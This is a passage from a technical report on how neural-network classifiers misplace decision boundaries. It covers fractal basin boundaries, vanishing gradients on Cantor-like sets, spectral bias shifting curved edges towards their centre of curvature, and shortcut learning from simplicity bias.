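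A smooth boundary has dimension D − 1, so a = 1. For a fractal boundary, a is less than 1, and if a = 0, the uncertain share doesn't shrink at all. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) shows this for a pendulum with friction and a periodic push, whose two basins look like white noise.

The Cantor set is the standard example whose dimension can be calculated exactly. To build it, we remove the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Each step leaves twice as many pieces, each a third as long, so the dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.631. The set lies on a line, where D = 1, so a is about 0.369. Dividing e by 3 shrinks the band only to two thirds of its size, and halving the band requires dividing e by about 6.5.

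Shipley (2019), in *Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes*, describes how to measure the exponent *a* when no formula is available. The method is to choose many points and count a point as uncertain if any tested point within *e* of it has a different label. This is repeated for several values of *e*, and the share of uncertain points is plotted against *e* on logarithmic scales. The slope is *a*. Shipley tried this with 100 million equally spaced points on Cantor-type sets whose exponents are known exactly, and the measured values agreed well.

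Exponents in simulated systems can be far lower than the Cantor set's. Lamb and Le (2026), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, simulated two connected model nerve cells, together described by four numbers. The cells settle into regular or chaotic firing depending on their starting state. Making e 256 times smaller reduced the uncertain share only from 84% to 37%. The fitted exponent was 0.182, so the boundary has a dimension of about 3.82 in a four-dimensional space.

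| Boundary | Dimension of space | Dimension of boundary | Exponent a | Reduction in e that halves the band | Reduction in e that cuts the band to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve in the plane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Cantor set on a line | 1 | 0.631 | 0.369 | 6.5 times | about 500 times |
| Lamb and Le's model cells | 4 | 3.818 | 0.182 | 45 times | about 300,000 times |

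Such low exponents don't seem to be limited to this pair of cells. *Ubiquity of Uncertainty in Neuron Systems* (2025) examined five models of this general kind and found fractal basin boundaries in all of them.

The size of the band depends on the constant C as well as the exponent. Daza and colleagues compare one disc with many smaller discs of the same total area. A hundred small discs have ten times as much edge as the single disc, so for small e their band is ten times as large, although a = 1 in both cases. For the alternating stripes 0.01 wide, a band with e = 0.005 covers everything. A network that can't resolve anything finer would do as badly on these stripes as on a fractal.

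The dimension of a table also depends on how its rows and columns are ordered. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) measured the dimension of the borders in tables that show which digit to carry when adding two numbers. Because the usual order of the digits is only one of several valid orderings, it took the lowest dimension across all of them. Studies of any network that receives its inputs as tokens, including Casper's, need a similar step, or the measurement may reflect the chosen ordering instead of the task.

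### How many straight pieces does a fractal need?

Approximating a fractal boundary closely takes many more straight sides than approximating a smooth curve, as the Koch snowflake shows. Its construction starts with an equilateral triangle and repeatedly replaces the middle third of each side with two sides of a smaller triangle pointing outward. Each step quadruples the number of sides but only reduces the area still missing to four ninths of what it was, whereas quadrupling the sides of a polygon inscribed in a circle reduces the missing area to about a sixteenth.

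| Number of straight sides | Area missed, circle | Area missed, snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.5% | 16.7% |
| 48 | 0.29% | 7.4% |
| 192 | 0.018% | 3.3% |

Reducing the lost area to 3.3% takes 192 sides for the snowflake and about 14 for the circle. The snowflake figures are for the polygons in the usual construction, and better-placed sides would lower them somewhat. A moderately larger network soon makes the chord error negligible on a smooth curve, but each added piece reduces the error much less on a fractal. A finite ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so its learned boundary can never match the fractal exactly.

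### Classifying the basins of the Lorenz system

Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021), in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, tested how well a network performs when the boundary becomes fractal. They used the Lorenz system, three equations that describe, in simplified form, a fluid layer heated from below. One parameter, r, depends on the physical conditions. Over most of the range of r they studied, the system settles at one of two fixed points, and the network had to predict which one from the three starting coordinates.

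The boundary between the two basins is smooth at low r. At r = 13.926, some trajectories start to wander chaotically before they settle, and parts of the boundary become fractal. For each value of r, Shena and colleagues drew starting points at random from a cube 100 units on a side, simulated where each one ended up and trained a network on the results. They kept 20% of the 100,000 labelled points for testing.

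On a flat slice through the cube, the network labelled 97% of points correctly at r = 12 and r = 16, and about 88% at r = 20. The boundary on this slice was still smooth at r = 16, although r had already passed 13.926. Shena and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at r = 20 to the fractal zones that appear on the slice at that value.

The network outputs an estimated probability of one of the two fixed points. At r = 12 and r = 16, this output was near 0.5 only along thin lines at the boundary. At r = 20, it was also near 0.5 throughout whole clouds that matched the fractal zones. This would be expected if the network can't resolve the fine structure, because the usual loss is lowest when the output equals the local share of each label. Errors then fill the clouds instead of following a curve. If the network were right half the time in the clouds and always right elsewhere, an error rate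 of 12% would mean that the clouds cover about 24% of the slice.

Shena and colleagues compared accuracy with basin entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Basin entropy*, define it by dividing the space into boxes and finding the share p of each label in each box. The entropy of a box is the sum of p log(1/p) over the labels, and the basin entropy S is the average over all boxes. With two labels, it ranges from 0, when every box has a single label, to log 2, about 0.69, when every box is an even mixture. Across values of r from 2 to 23, the best-fitting line was

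$$\text{accuracy}=1.085-0.85\,S.$$

The line can't be right everywhere, because it gives more than 100% accuracy when S is below 0.1. For an even mixture, it gives a reasonable value of about 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The slope also changes, from −0.23 for r below 13.5 to −0.8 for r above 14, so extra mixing went with a much larger loss of accuracy once the boundary had become partly fractal.

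This is good evidence that accuracy falls as the labels become more mixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of roughness. Basin entropy depends on the size of the boundary and the number of labels as well as on the uncertainty exponent, as Daza and colleagues show. Shena and colleagues also used only 25 boxes for the whole cube. Boxes that large will contain mixed labels even when the boundary is smooth, and the measured entropy did stay above zero at low r.

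Shena and colleagues call the fractal zones a natural barrier to accuracy and see no substantial benefit in a more complex network. That is plausible for their data. If 80,000 training points are spread evenly through the cube, they are about 2.3 units apart, and examples can't reveal structure much finer than their spacing. But the barrier isn't absolute. The equations determine every label, so someone who knows them can compute the outcome for almost any exact starting point. More examples would also reveal more of the structure, although with a low exponent each improvement takes many more of them.

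The more recent *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier's uncertainty to locate basin boundaries, including those of the Lorenz system. Its simplest test case is Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step until it reaches a solution of an equation. The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions among the complex numbers. The starting guesses that lead to each solution form a basin, and the boundary between the three basins is fractal. Crabtree and colleagues trained a classifier on a grid of 40,000 starting guesses. They then ran it several times on a finer grid of 160,000, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and measured how uncertain the combined predictions were. They kept the most uncertain 10% of points as an approximation of the boundary and trained a second network to generate more points like them.

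The generated points closely matched the uncertain points, which shows that the second network learned what the classifier was uncertain about, but not that either network found the true boundary. Because the selected region is always a fixed 10%, it has the same area whether the boundary is smooth or rough, so its width does not measure roughness.

Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Finite networks smooth out fractal boundaries. High uncertainty may mean that a boundary is near or just that training points are scarce. A classifier may also be confidently wrong where the boundary is complicated and there are few examples near it. The outputs near 0.5 in the Lorenz experiment are therefore a useful warning, but a confident output doesn't show that the network has resolved the boundary.

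*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) applies the uncertainty exponent to a network's starting weights rather than its inputs. The method is to change the weights slightly, train both versions and check whether they end up in the same place. The results bear on whether a training run can be reproduced, not on how rough the learned boundary is.

### Boundaries that a deep network can represent but may not learn

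More layers can help a network represent a fractal-like boundary, because the boundary repeats itself. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied sets built in a finite number of steps like those of the Cantor set. Points in the set are labeled positive and points in the gaps negative. Half of the examples are positive, and no positive example lies very close to an edge.

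A deep network can classify such a set by folding it. For the Cantor set, a few units can stretch the left third of the interval onto the whole interval, do the same with the right third, and mark anything in the middle third as negative. The next layers apply the same operation to the result. The point 0.2 is in the left third and moves to 0.6, in the middle third, so it falls in a gap at the second step. The point 0.7 moves to 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.9 and back to 0.7, so it never falls in a gap.

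Each fold acts on all the copies at once, so the network needs only a few more layers for each extra level of detail. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that for a Cantor set with 20 levels, a network with 41 layers of 10 units can label every example correctly. A network with one hidden layer would need more than 500,000 units, because with one-dimensional input each unit adds only one bend to the output.

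Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that whether training finds such a solution depends on where the negative examples lie. They describe this with an approximation curve, P(j), which is the share of examples that a classifier would label correctly if it used only the first j levels of the set and labelled everything still left at that stage positive. P(0) is always 0.5, since half of the examples are positive. With five levels and the negative examples spread evenly over them, P(1) to P(5) are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If all the negative examples are in the finest gaps, the curve stays at 0.5 through the fourth level and jumps to 1 at the fifth.

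A classifier that uses only the first four levels misclassifies every point in the finest gaps, which are missed islands in terms of the band argument. These errors are close to the true boundary, which runs around each gap, but can be far from the learned one. They would appear as specks scattered throughout the set instead of a band around its outline.

The approximation curve matters for training because gradients can vanish when the negative examples are in the finest gaps. At the start of training, the network has random weights and a limited number of hinges. The pieces of a late level of the Cantor set are so short in total that probably none of them contains a hinge, so the network's output is a straight line on each piece. If all the negative examples lie in still finer gaps, each piece contains equal shares of positive and negative examples, and by symmetry their average position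 is the same. Any change to a straight line that improves the scores of the positive examples then worsens those of the negative ones by the same amount, so the gradient is zero.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved a version of this for a particular loss and way of choosing the starting weights. With high probability, every component of the gradient is at most 5(P(j) − 0.5), where P(j) is the value of the approximation curve at a sufficiently late level j. If that value is still 0.5, the gradient averaged over all possible examples is exactly zero and the error rate is 50%. Real training uses random batches, whose gradients aren't exactly zero, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the loss is so flat that these random steps are very unlikely to help. They conjecture that, well beyond this setting, gradient training of deep networks will fail on any task where shallow networks can do hardly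 better than guessing.

The theorem applies only to extremely fine sets. For a network with 5 layers of 100 units and a 90% guarantee, it takes effect only after about 36 levels, when the pieces are about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ long. That is less than the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1 in double-precision arithmetic. The theorem shows how fine detail can remove the gradient, but it doesn't cover any set that one could easily train on.

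The experiments used sets with only five levels, so they test whether the problem appears much earlier. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 points in the plane from each of four fractals, with six approximation curves ranging from coarse to fine. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with the coarsest curve, the best five-layer network reached 99% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best one-layer network. With the two finest curves, the best five-layer networks reached only 76% and 78%.

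| Fractal | Smallest pieces after five levels | Best accuracy, coarsest curve | Best accuracy, finest curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 243 | 98% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 1,024 | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 3,125 | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 3,125 | 86% | 59% |

Within each row, the two accuracy columns share the same true boundary, with the same length, dimension and uncertainty exponent. Only the positions of the negative examples change. The drop from 99% to 78% on the Cantor set therefore can't come from the boundary's roughness alone. Accuracy also depends on how many of the examples require the boundary's fine detail to classify.

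Lack of capacity probably does not explain the low scores. On the finest Cantor task, accuracy was 78% with 100 units per layer but 61% with 400. A wider network can represent everything that a narrower one can, so training must have failed to find the better solution in the wider network. All the scores are slightly inflated because Malach and Shalev-Shwartz report the best test result reached during training.

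Scarce data could account for part of the pattern. With about 25,000 positive training examples, there are about 100 for each of the smallest pieces of the Sierpinski triangle, 24 for each piece of the Cantor set and 8 for each piece of the other two fractals. The Sierpinski triangle is also the only one on which the finer curves did no harm, provided the network was wide enough. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that its small number of pieces makes the task fairly easy. Ranking the fractals by dimension would give the wrong order of difficulty here, since in their standard forms the Sierpinski triangle has dimension 1.58 and the Vicsek fractal 1.46. Training on the finest curves with ten times as many examples would help to separate the effect of scarce data from that of vanishing gradients. If accuracy on the Cantor set stayed near 78%, vanishing gradients would be the more likely cause.

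## How does spectral bias move a boundary?

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's networks missed fine detail because it produced almost no gradient. More often, fine detail produces a small gradient, and the network learns it late in training. This tendency to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias. In a classifier that hasn't finished training, it should move curved edges of the learned boundary towards their centre of curvature and remove small islands.

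### Slow waves first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on sums of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Xu and colleagues independently observed the same thing that year. Rahaman and colleagues also randomly changed the weights of a trained network and found that this damaged its fit to the high-frequency waves most, which suggests that those waves need more finely tuned weights.

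In *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, Macià and Nakamura (2026) analysed a model simple enough to show exactly how the delay arises. The model takes a single number between 0 and 1 as input and has one hidden layer of ReLU units with hinges at fixed positions. Training minimises the squared error by adjusting only each unit's output weight and a straight line added to the output.

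The error at the start of training is a sum of fixed patterns, called modes, which look much like sine waves of increasing frequency. Each gradient step multiplies the amount of mode j in the error by a constant factor, and the modes don't affect one another. After n steps with step size ε, the error is

$$e_n=\sum_j (1-2\varepsilon\lambda_j)^n\,c_j\,u_j,\qquad \lambda_j\approx C\,j^{-4},$$

where $u_j$ is the mode, $c_j$ is how much of it the error contained at the start, and C is a constant. The number $\lambda_j$ is the mode's eigenvalue, which sets how fast the mode decays.

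The fourth power comes from the shape of a ReLU unit's output, a ramp that starts at the hinge. The gradient for a unit's weight is the average of the error multiplied by this ramp. When the error is a fast wave, its positive and negative halves nearly cancel, leaving a gradient proportional to 1/j². The weight updates then change the network's output by a sum of ramps, which smooths the correction and adds a second factor of 1/j².

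A mode with ten times the frequency therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to learn. If mode 1 took 50 steps to halve and the law held for higher modes, mode 10 would take 500,000 steps and mode 20 8 million.

The exponent isn't universal. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows as the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes 100 times as long to learn. One would expect a square law if training also moves the hinges, because moving a hinge changes the output by a step instead of a ramp, and averaging a wave against a step leaves 1/j instead of 1/j². A low frequency doesn't guarantee fast learning either. The same analysis shows that the two-layer networks it studied can't represent waves of odd frequency if their units lack bias terms, the constants that set where each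 hinge lies.

### The kernel picture

The same argument works for larger networks if their output changes almost linearly with their weights during training. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_w \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w}.$$

Here f is the network's output and the sum runs over all its weights. Listing the kernel's values for every pair of training inputs gives a matrix. As Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, the error along each eigenvector of this matrix shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If the outputs start near zero, training has learned a share

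$$1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

of mode i by time t. Modes with large eigenvalues are soon complete, while those with tiny eigenvalues may never make visible progress.

The kernel stays constant only in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In a network of ordinary size, it changes during training, and the prediction gets worse. When Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 80 units on a sum of three sine waves, the theory described early training well but not later training.

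### From a blurred label to a shifted edge

Every input inside a region is labeled 1, and every other input is labeled 0. The jump at the region's edge contains waves of all frequencies, and their heights fall only in proportion to 1/frequency. A network that has learned just the low-frequency waves therefore outputs a blurred copy of the labels, with a gradual slope in place of the jump. Its predicted boundary is where this slope crosses one half.

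With one input and one jump, a symmetric blur makes the scores near the jump less accurate but causes no misclassifications, because the blurred score still crosses one half exactly where the jump was. With two inputs, the effect on the labels depends on the boundary's shape.

If the blur is Gaussian with width s, the blurred value at a point is an average of the labels around it, weighted by a bell curve of standard deviation s in each direction. If the origin is on the edge, the x-axis runs along the tangent, and the region lies below, then an edge of curvature k follows y = −kx²/2 near the origin.

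1. If the edge is straight, exactly half of the weight falls on the region. The value is one half and the edge stays put.
2. If the edge is curved, a sliver of thickness kx²/2 between the tangent and the edge is missing from the region. The average of x² under the bell curve is s², so the average thickness is s²k/2.
3. A thin layer at the edge carries weight $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ per unit of thickness. The value at the true edge is therefore below one half by $(s^2k/2)/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$.
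4. Moving a distance d towards the centre of curvature raises the value by about $d/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. It reaches one half again when

$$d=\frac{s^2k}{2}.$$

For a disc of radius 10 and a blur of width 3, the shift is 9 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.45. The blurred value at the true edge is about 0.44, so the network labels a thin rim of the disc "outside".

The formula works well while the blur is narrow compared with the radius. With s = 3, it compares with direct calculation as follows:

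| Shape | Shift from the formula | Calculated shift | Share of area lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight edge | 0 | 0 | none |
| Disc, radius 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09% |
| Disc, radius 10 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9% |
| Disc, radius 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 40% |
| Disc, radius 3 | 1.5 | disc vanishes | 100% |

The smallest disc vanishes because even its centre falls below one half. The value at the centre of a disc of radius R is 1 − exp(−R²/2s²), which is less than one half when R is below 1.18s. A long strip has straight edges, but it also vanishes when it is narrower than about 1.35s, because the blur at each edge reaches past the other.

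If the classes instead form alternating stripes of equal width, the blurred value still crosses one half at every edge by symmetry, however fine the stripes are. But if each stripe is as wide as s, the value varies only between 0.495 and 0.505, so almost any other error in the output would erase the pattern.

In the wavy-curve example from the start of this report, a blur of width 0.085 is enough to erase the separate disc of radius 0.1, but it leaves most of the waves in place. A blur of width 0.4 reduces the waves to roughly 6% of their height, so the learned boundary is nearly a plain circle, slightly too small. As training narrows the blur, the network would learn the circle first, then the waves and finally the disc.

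Mislabelled examples can create islands too, and a blur suppresses these false islands as readily as true ones. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* reports that when some training labels were corrupted, accuracy on clean test data rose sharply at first. Similarly, when Rahaman and colleagues added a rapidly varying wave to the training targets for handwritten digits, the error on the clean targets fell early in training, then rose as the network learned the wave. Stopping early therefore removes false detail, but it also removes true detail of the same size.

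### A theorem about blurring and cutting

Mathematicians knew about this shift long before anyone connected it with neural networks. In 1992 Merriman, Bence and Osher proposed a way to simulate surfaces that move at a speed proportional to their curvature, such as the boundaries between crystal grains in a metal. *A simplified threshold dynamics algorithm for isotropic surface energies* (2018) describes their method, which alternates between blurring the region and keeping the points where the result exceeds one half. *A variational method for multiphase area-preserving interface motions* (2012) includes a derivation for a related scheme in the plane.

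Fuchs and Laux (2022) prove a precise version of this in *Strong convergence of the thresholding scheme for the mean curvature flow*. They blur with a Gaussian whose weights are proportional to exp(−|x|²/4h), so s² = 2h. For a sufficiently smooth boundary, one round of blurring and cutting moves each point inward by hH, with an error of order h². In the plane, H is the curvature k, so hH equals s²k/2. For the disc of radius 10, h = 4.5 and k = 0.1, which again gives a shift of 0.45.

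Their method starts each round from a sharp region, so the shifts add up and a disc eventually shrinks to nothing. In training, the true labels stay fixed while the blur narrows, so the learned boundary should approach the true one from the side of the centre of curvature.

In more than two dimensions, H is the sum of the principal curvatures, not their average. Curvatures of opposite sign can cancel, so a saddle that bends equally both ways does not move to leading order. On a sphere, the curvatures all add. A blur with s = 0.01 moves the edge of a disc of radius 1 by only 0.00005, but it moves a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions by about 0.025. Small blurs could therefore matter much more in high dimensions if they act equally in every direction. The blur in trained networks probably doesn't, because the data usually vary much more in some directions than in others.

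### How far does the Gaussian picture carry over?

A real network isn't a Gaussian filter, but the direction of the shift doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape. Fuchs and Laux extend their theorem to a broad class of other blurs, including some with partly negative weights. For a blur in the plane that is the same in all directions, their result becomes

$$d\approx\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{\int X^2K(X)\,dX}{\int K(X)\,dX},$$

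where K(X) is the blur's weight at distance X along the tangent. The fraction replaces s².

Suppose that training in the plane followed the fourth-power law, so that the network had learned a share 1 − exp(−(a/ω)⁴) of every wave with frequency ω, measured in radians per unit length. Unlike a Gaussian blur, this filter leaves slow waves almost untouched. The formula still gives a shift of about 0.37k/a², the same as for a Gaussian of width 0.86/a. So a network that has learned 63% of each wave of length L shifts gently curved edges about as much as a Gaussian blur of width 0.14L does.

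The law also gives a rough idea of how long the errors last. The shift is proportional to s², the square of the blur's width. Under the fourth-power law, the width is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of training steps, so the shift is inversely proportional to the square root, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps. Under the square law, it takes ten times as many. Neither estimate is reliable for a particular network, but both imply that errors on curved edges fade gradually.

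This description may not hold for real classifiers. The filter has the same shape everywhere only if the data are evenly spread and, in the one-layer model, the hinges are too. Most classifiers also don't use squared error, and the usual classification loss has a small gradient wherever the network is already confident and correct. Later training therefore concentrates on points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which probably sharpens edges faster than the kernel model predicts. Once the blur is narrower than the network's straight segments, the chord errors from the previous section will dominate.

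The mechanism is also too weak to explain the errors Casper's transformer makes on curved edges. A blur of 3 cells would move an edge with a radius of 500 cells by only 0.009 cells.

More training helps only where there are examples. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how networks fill in the rest. Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks to approximate functions from theoretical physics, supplying only a symmetry condition, the behaviour near one end and the value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these requirements, but the trained networks came within a few percent of the true ones. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to spectral bias, because the true functions are unusually smooth. The same bias causes errors when a classifier's true boundary has a narrow bulge with no examples in it. The network's smooth boundary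 cuts the bulge off, and longer training provides no examples that would correct the error.

### Frequency depends on the encoding

Whether a boundary is "high-frequency" depends on how the inputs are represented. Multiplying a coordinate by ten makes stripes along it ten times as wide without changing the target rule, and under the fourth-power law the network would learn them 10,000 times faster.

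Rahaman and colleagues demonstrated this with a classification task. They placed training points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and labelled each point by whether a sine wave running along the curve was above or below a threshold there. They varied the number of petals from 0, which gives a circle, to 20, and the frequency of the wave from 50 to 400. For the same labels along the curve, networks were more accurate when the flower had more petals, because the folds let a function that varies slowly across the plane vary quickly along the curve. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights both classified the points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly but disagreed widely elsewhere in the plane.

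For strings of bits, the natural waves are parities, which record whether a chosen group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that a parity's frequency is the number of bits in its group. A label that copies one bit has frequency 1, while the parity of an entire ten-bit string has frequency 10 and changes whenever any single bit flips. Curvature has no obvious meaning for such a rule, so the formula for the shift doesn't apply. The same is true of any network that reads its inputs as unordered tokens, at least until training has given the tokens an order.

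The spread of the data also affects learning speed. Suppose a linear model has two unrelated inputs, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The eigenvalue for each input is its variance, so the model learns the first input's effect 100 times as fast as the second's, even though neither effect involves a wave. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) finds a comparable link in deep networks with smooth activation functions. In the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, at one critical choice of starting weights, the tangent kernel becomes exactly proportional to the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. What the network learns quickly then depends on which inputs it treats as similar before training.

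Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, measured spectral bias in networks that predict how a curve, such as the profile of a wave, will look at a later time. They split the solutions in the training data into patterns, ordered by how much of the data each accounts for. For two standard equations, the networks learned the dominant, slowly varying patterns best. Yet most of the total error came from patterns of large and intermediate importance, because the poorly learned minor patterns contributed little to the solutions. Similarly, a classifier's errors should depend on both how late it learns a feature and how many labels depend on that feature.

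### Remedies and their costs

If the encoding determines which functions vary slowly, an obvious remedy is to change the encoding. Fourier features replace or supplement each coordinate with its sines and cosines at many frequencies, so the network receives high-frequency waves as inputs and doesn't have to learn them.

*Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain network with one that used Fourier features on an equation whose solution oscillates faster towards the edges of a square. The features cut the relative error from 5.3% to 0.7%. On a version with faster oscillation, the plain network failed, with an error of about 700%, while the network with features had an error of 7.2%. The paper's own design adds an attention mechanism that adjusts the weight of each frequency from point to point, and it roughly halved the remaining errors,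 to 0.38% and 3.4%.

Feng and colleagues also fitted two functions with sudden jumps. On a checkerboard, attention reduced the error from 0.28% to 0.044%, or 6.4-fold. On a function with a jump along a wavy line, it reduced the error from 1.04% to 0.45%, or 2.3-fold. Both networks already had Fourier features, so the figures measure what attention adds. The errors were measured on the training grid, so they are weak evidence about the points in between. Maps of small areas around the jumps also show smaller errors with attention, but they show how far the output is from the right value, not where it crosses the halfway level, so they don't reveal whether the curved edge had shifted.

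The choice of loss can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. In another of their experiments, a network fitted a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 6 and 36. With the ordinary squared error, it learned the two slower waves first. When the loss instead measured how badly the output violated an equation for its second derivative, the network learned the fastest wave first and still had a large error on the slowest. Taking two derivatives and squaring multiplies each wave's weight in the loss by the fourth power of its frequency, which would offset the decay in the one-layer model.

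Changing the activation function has had less consistent results. Macià and Nakamura proposed replacing ReLU with a peaked function, e^(−|x|). It performed about as well as ReLU on handwritten digits, but the fourth-power law stayed the same. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks instead learn the function on each connection. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* and concluded that these networks have less spectral bias. Most of the comparisons they list favour Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, but in one comparison these networks did no better than ordinary ones, or did worse, on functions that aren't smooth. This result is relevant to classifiers because labels change abruptly at a class boundary.

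Preconditioned training leaves the network alone and rescales each gradient step to speed up the slow modes. With the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a mode with eigenvalue λ decays at the rate

$$\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\lambda},$$

where μ is a setting that the user chooses. Take two modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, the ratio that the fourth-power law gives for a tenfold difference in frequency. Ordinary training learns the first 10,000 times as fast. With μ = 0.0001, the rates are almost 1 and exactly 0.5, so the first is only twice as fast. The related Gauss–Newton method gives all modes the same rate, except those with eigenvalues below a numerical cutoff, which it doesn't learn at all. In Jiang and colleagues' test with three sine waves, the errors at the ten lowest frequencies did fall at a nearly uniform rate under Gauss–Newton.

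Removing spectral bias speeds up the fit to the training labels but can worsen performance on unseen data. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. A version of Gauss–Newton raised accuracy on unseen sums sooner than Adam, a standard training method, but accuracy then stalled at 45%, while Adam reached 100%. Switching from Gauss–Newton to Adam partway through training brought accuracy to 100%. A similar switch worked on handwritten digits.

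### Do classifiers' errors follow the prediction?

No published experiment seems to have tested the curvature shift directly in a classifier. Rahaman and colleagues reported overall accuracy on their flower-shaped curves, but not where along the curve the errors fell. In Shena and colleagues' work on the Lorenz system, outputs were near one half throughout whole fractal zones. Blurring would produce this pattern, but scarce data would too.

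One could test this directly, with little compute, by training a network to classify points in a plane where the true boundaries are a straight line and circles of several radii. The training set should have plenty of examples everywhere, and the learned boundary should be recorded at intervals. If spectral bias is the cause, the boundary's shift at any moment should be roughly proportional to one over the radius for the larger discs, and the smallest discs should appear last.

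Checking which side of the boundary the errors fall on would help to rule out a shortage of straight segments as the cause. Blurring a curved edge produces errors on its inner side, towards the centre of curvature, whereas well-placed segments cross the edge and leave errors on both sides. Further training should also reduce the errors from blur, while fixing those from too few segments should require a larger network.

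## When does simplicity bias cause errors far from the boundary?

Spectral bias leaves errors in thin rims along curved edges and in small missing islands, which shrink during training. Networks also make errors that fill large regions and don't shrink. A common cause is a shortcut, a simple rule that gives the correct label for most training examples but disagrees with the target rule elsewhere. With two labels, a network that has learned the shortcut misclassifies every input on which the two rules disagree, however far that input is from the true boundary.

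Simplicity bias is networks' tendency to learn a simple function when several fit the training data. Spectral bias is the version in which "simple" means slowly varying, and it mainly affects what networks learn first. Other versions affect which function the network ends up with. A network that uses a shortcut may already fit its training labels, in which case more training on the same examples corrects little.

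### What counts as simple?

Researchers measure simplicity in at least four ways:

- Description length: the number of bits it takes to write the function down. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description in general, so studies estimate it, for example from how well a table of the function's outputs compresses.
- Linear pieces: Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the fewest straight pieces that a boundary needs to get the best accuracy a feature allows. A feature is one property of the input, such as a coordinate or an animal's colour.
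- Input directions: a function is simple if it depends on only a few directions in input space. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use this idea to define the bias formally.
- Frequency content: a function is simple if it consists mostly of slow waves.

These measures rank even very basic rules differently.

| Rule in the plane | Description | Straight pieces | Input directions | Main frequencies |
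|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | short | 1 | 1 | low |
| One circle | short | no finite number is exact | 2 | low |
| 100 equal stripes | short | 99 | 1 | high |
| 100 stripes of arbitrary widths | long | 99 | 1 | high |

Measures of simplicity bias can also disagree about the same trained network. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. They replaced the ReLUs in one model with progressively smoother functions, which should strengthen the bias. Their measure, the model's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones, rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies along a path from one image to another, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A claim that one network has a stronger simplicity bias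 than another therefore means little unless it names the measure.

### How a shortcut fills a region with errors

Suppose points lie in a square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, and a point is "positive" when y is above 0, so the true boundary is a horizontal line. If 95% of the training examples come from the two quadrants where x and y have the same sign, the rule "positive when x is above 0" classifies 95% of them correctly.

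A network that learns this rule has a vertical learned boundary. It misclassifies the other two quadrants, which make up half of the square but hold only 5% of the examples. If the errors are spread evenly there, only a tenth of them lie within 0.1 of the true boundary. For example, the network misclassifies the point (0.9, −0.9), which is 0.9 away from both boundaries. The band argument still holds, but it doesn't narrow down where the errors are, because the two boundaries are up to 1 apart and a band extending that far on each side of the true boundary covers the whole square.

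The problem doesn't show up in test accuracy as long as the test examples come from the same mixture. If new inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the error rate rises from 5% to 50% without any change in the network. In a more familiar example from Shah and colleagues, a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour does well until it is tested on polar bears, when it misclassifies all of them, including those that look nothing like a swan.

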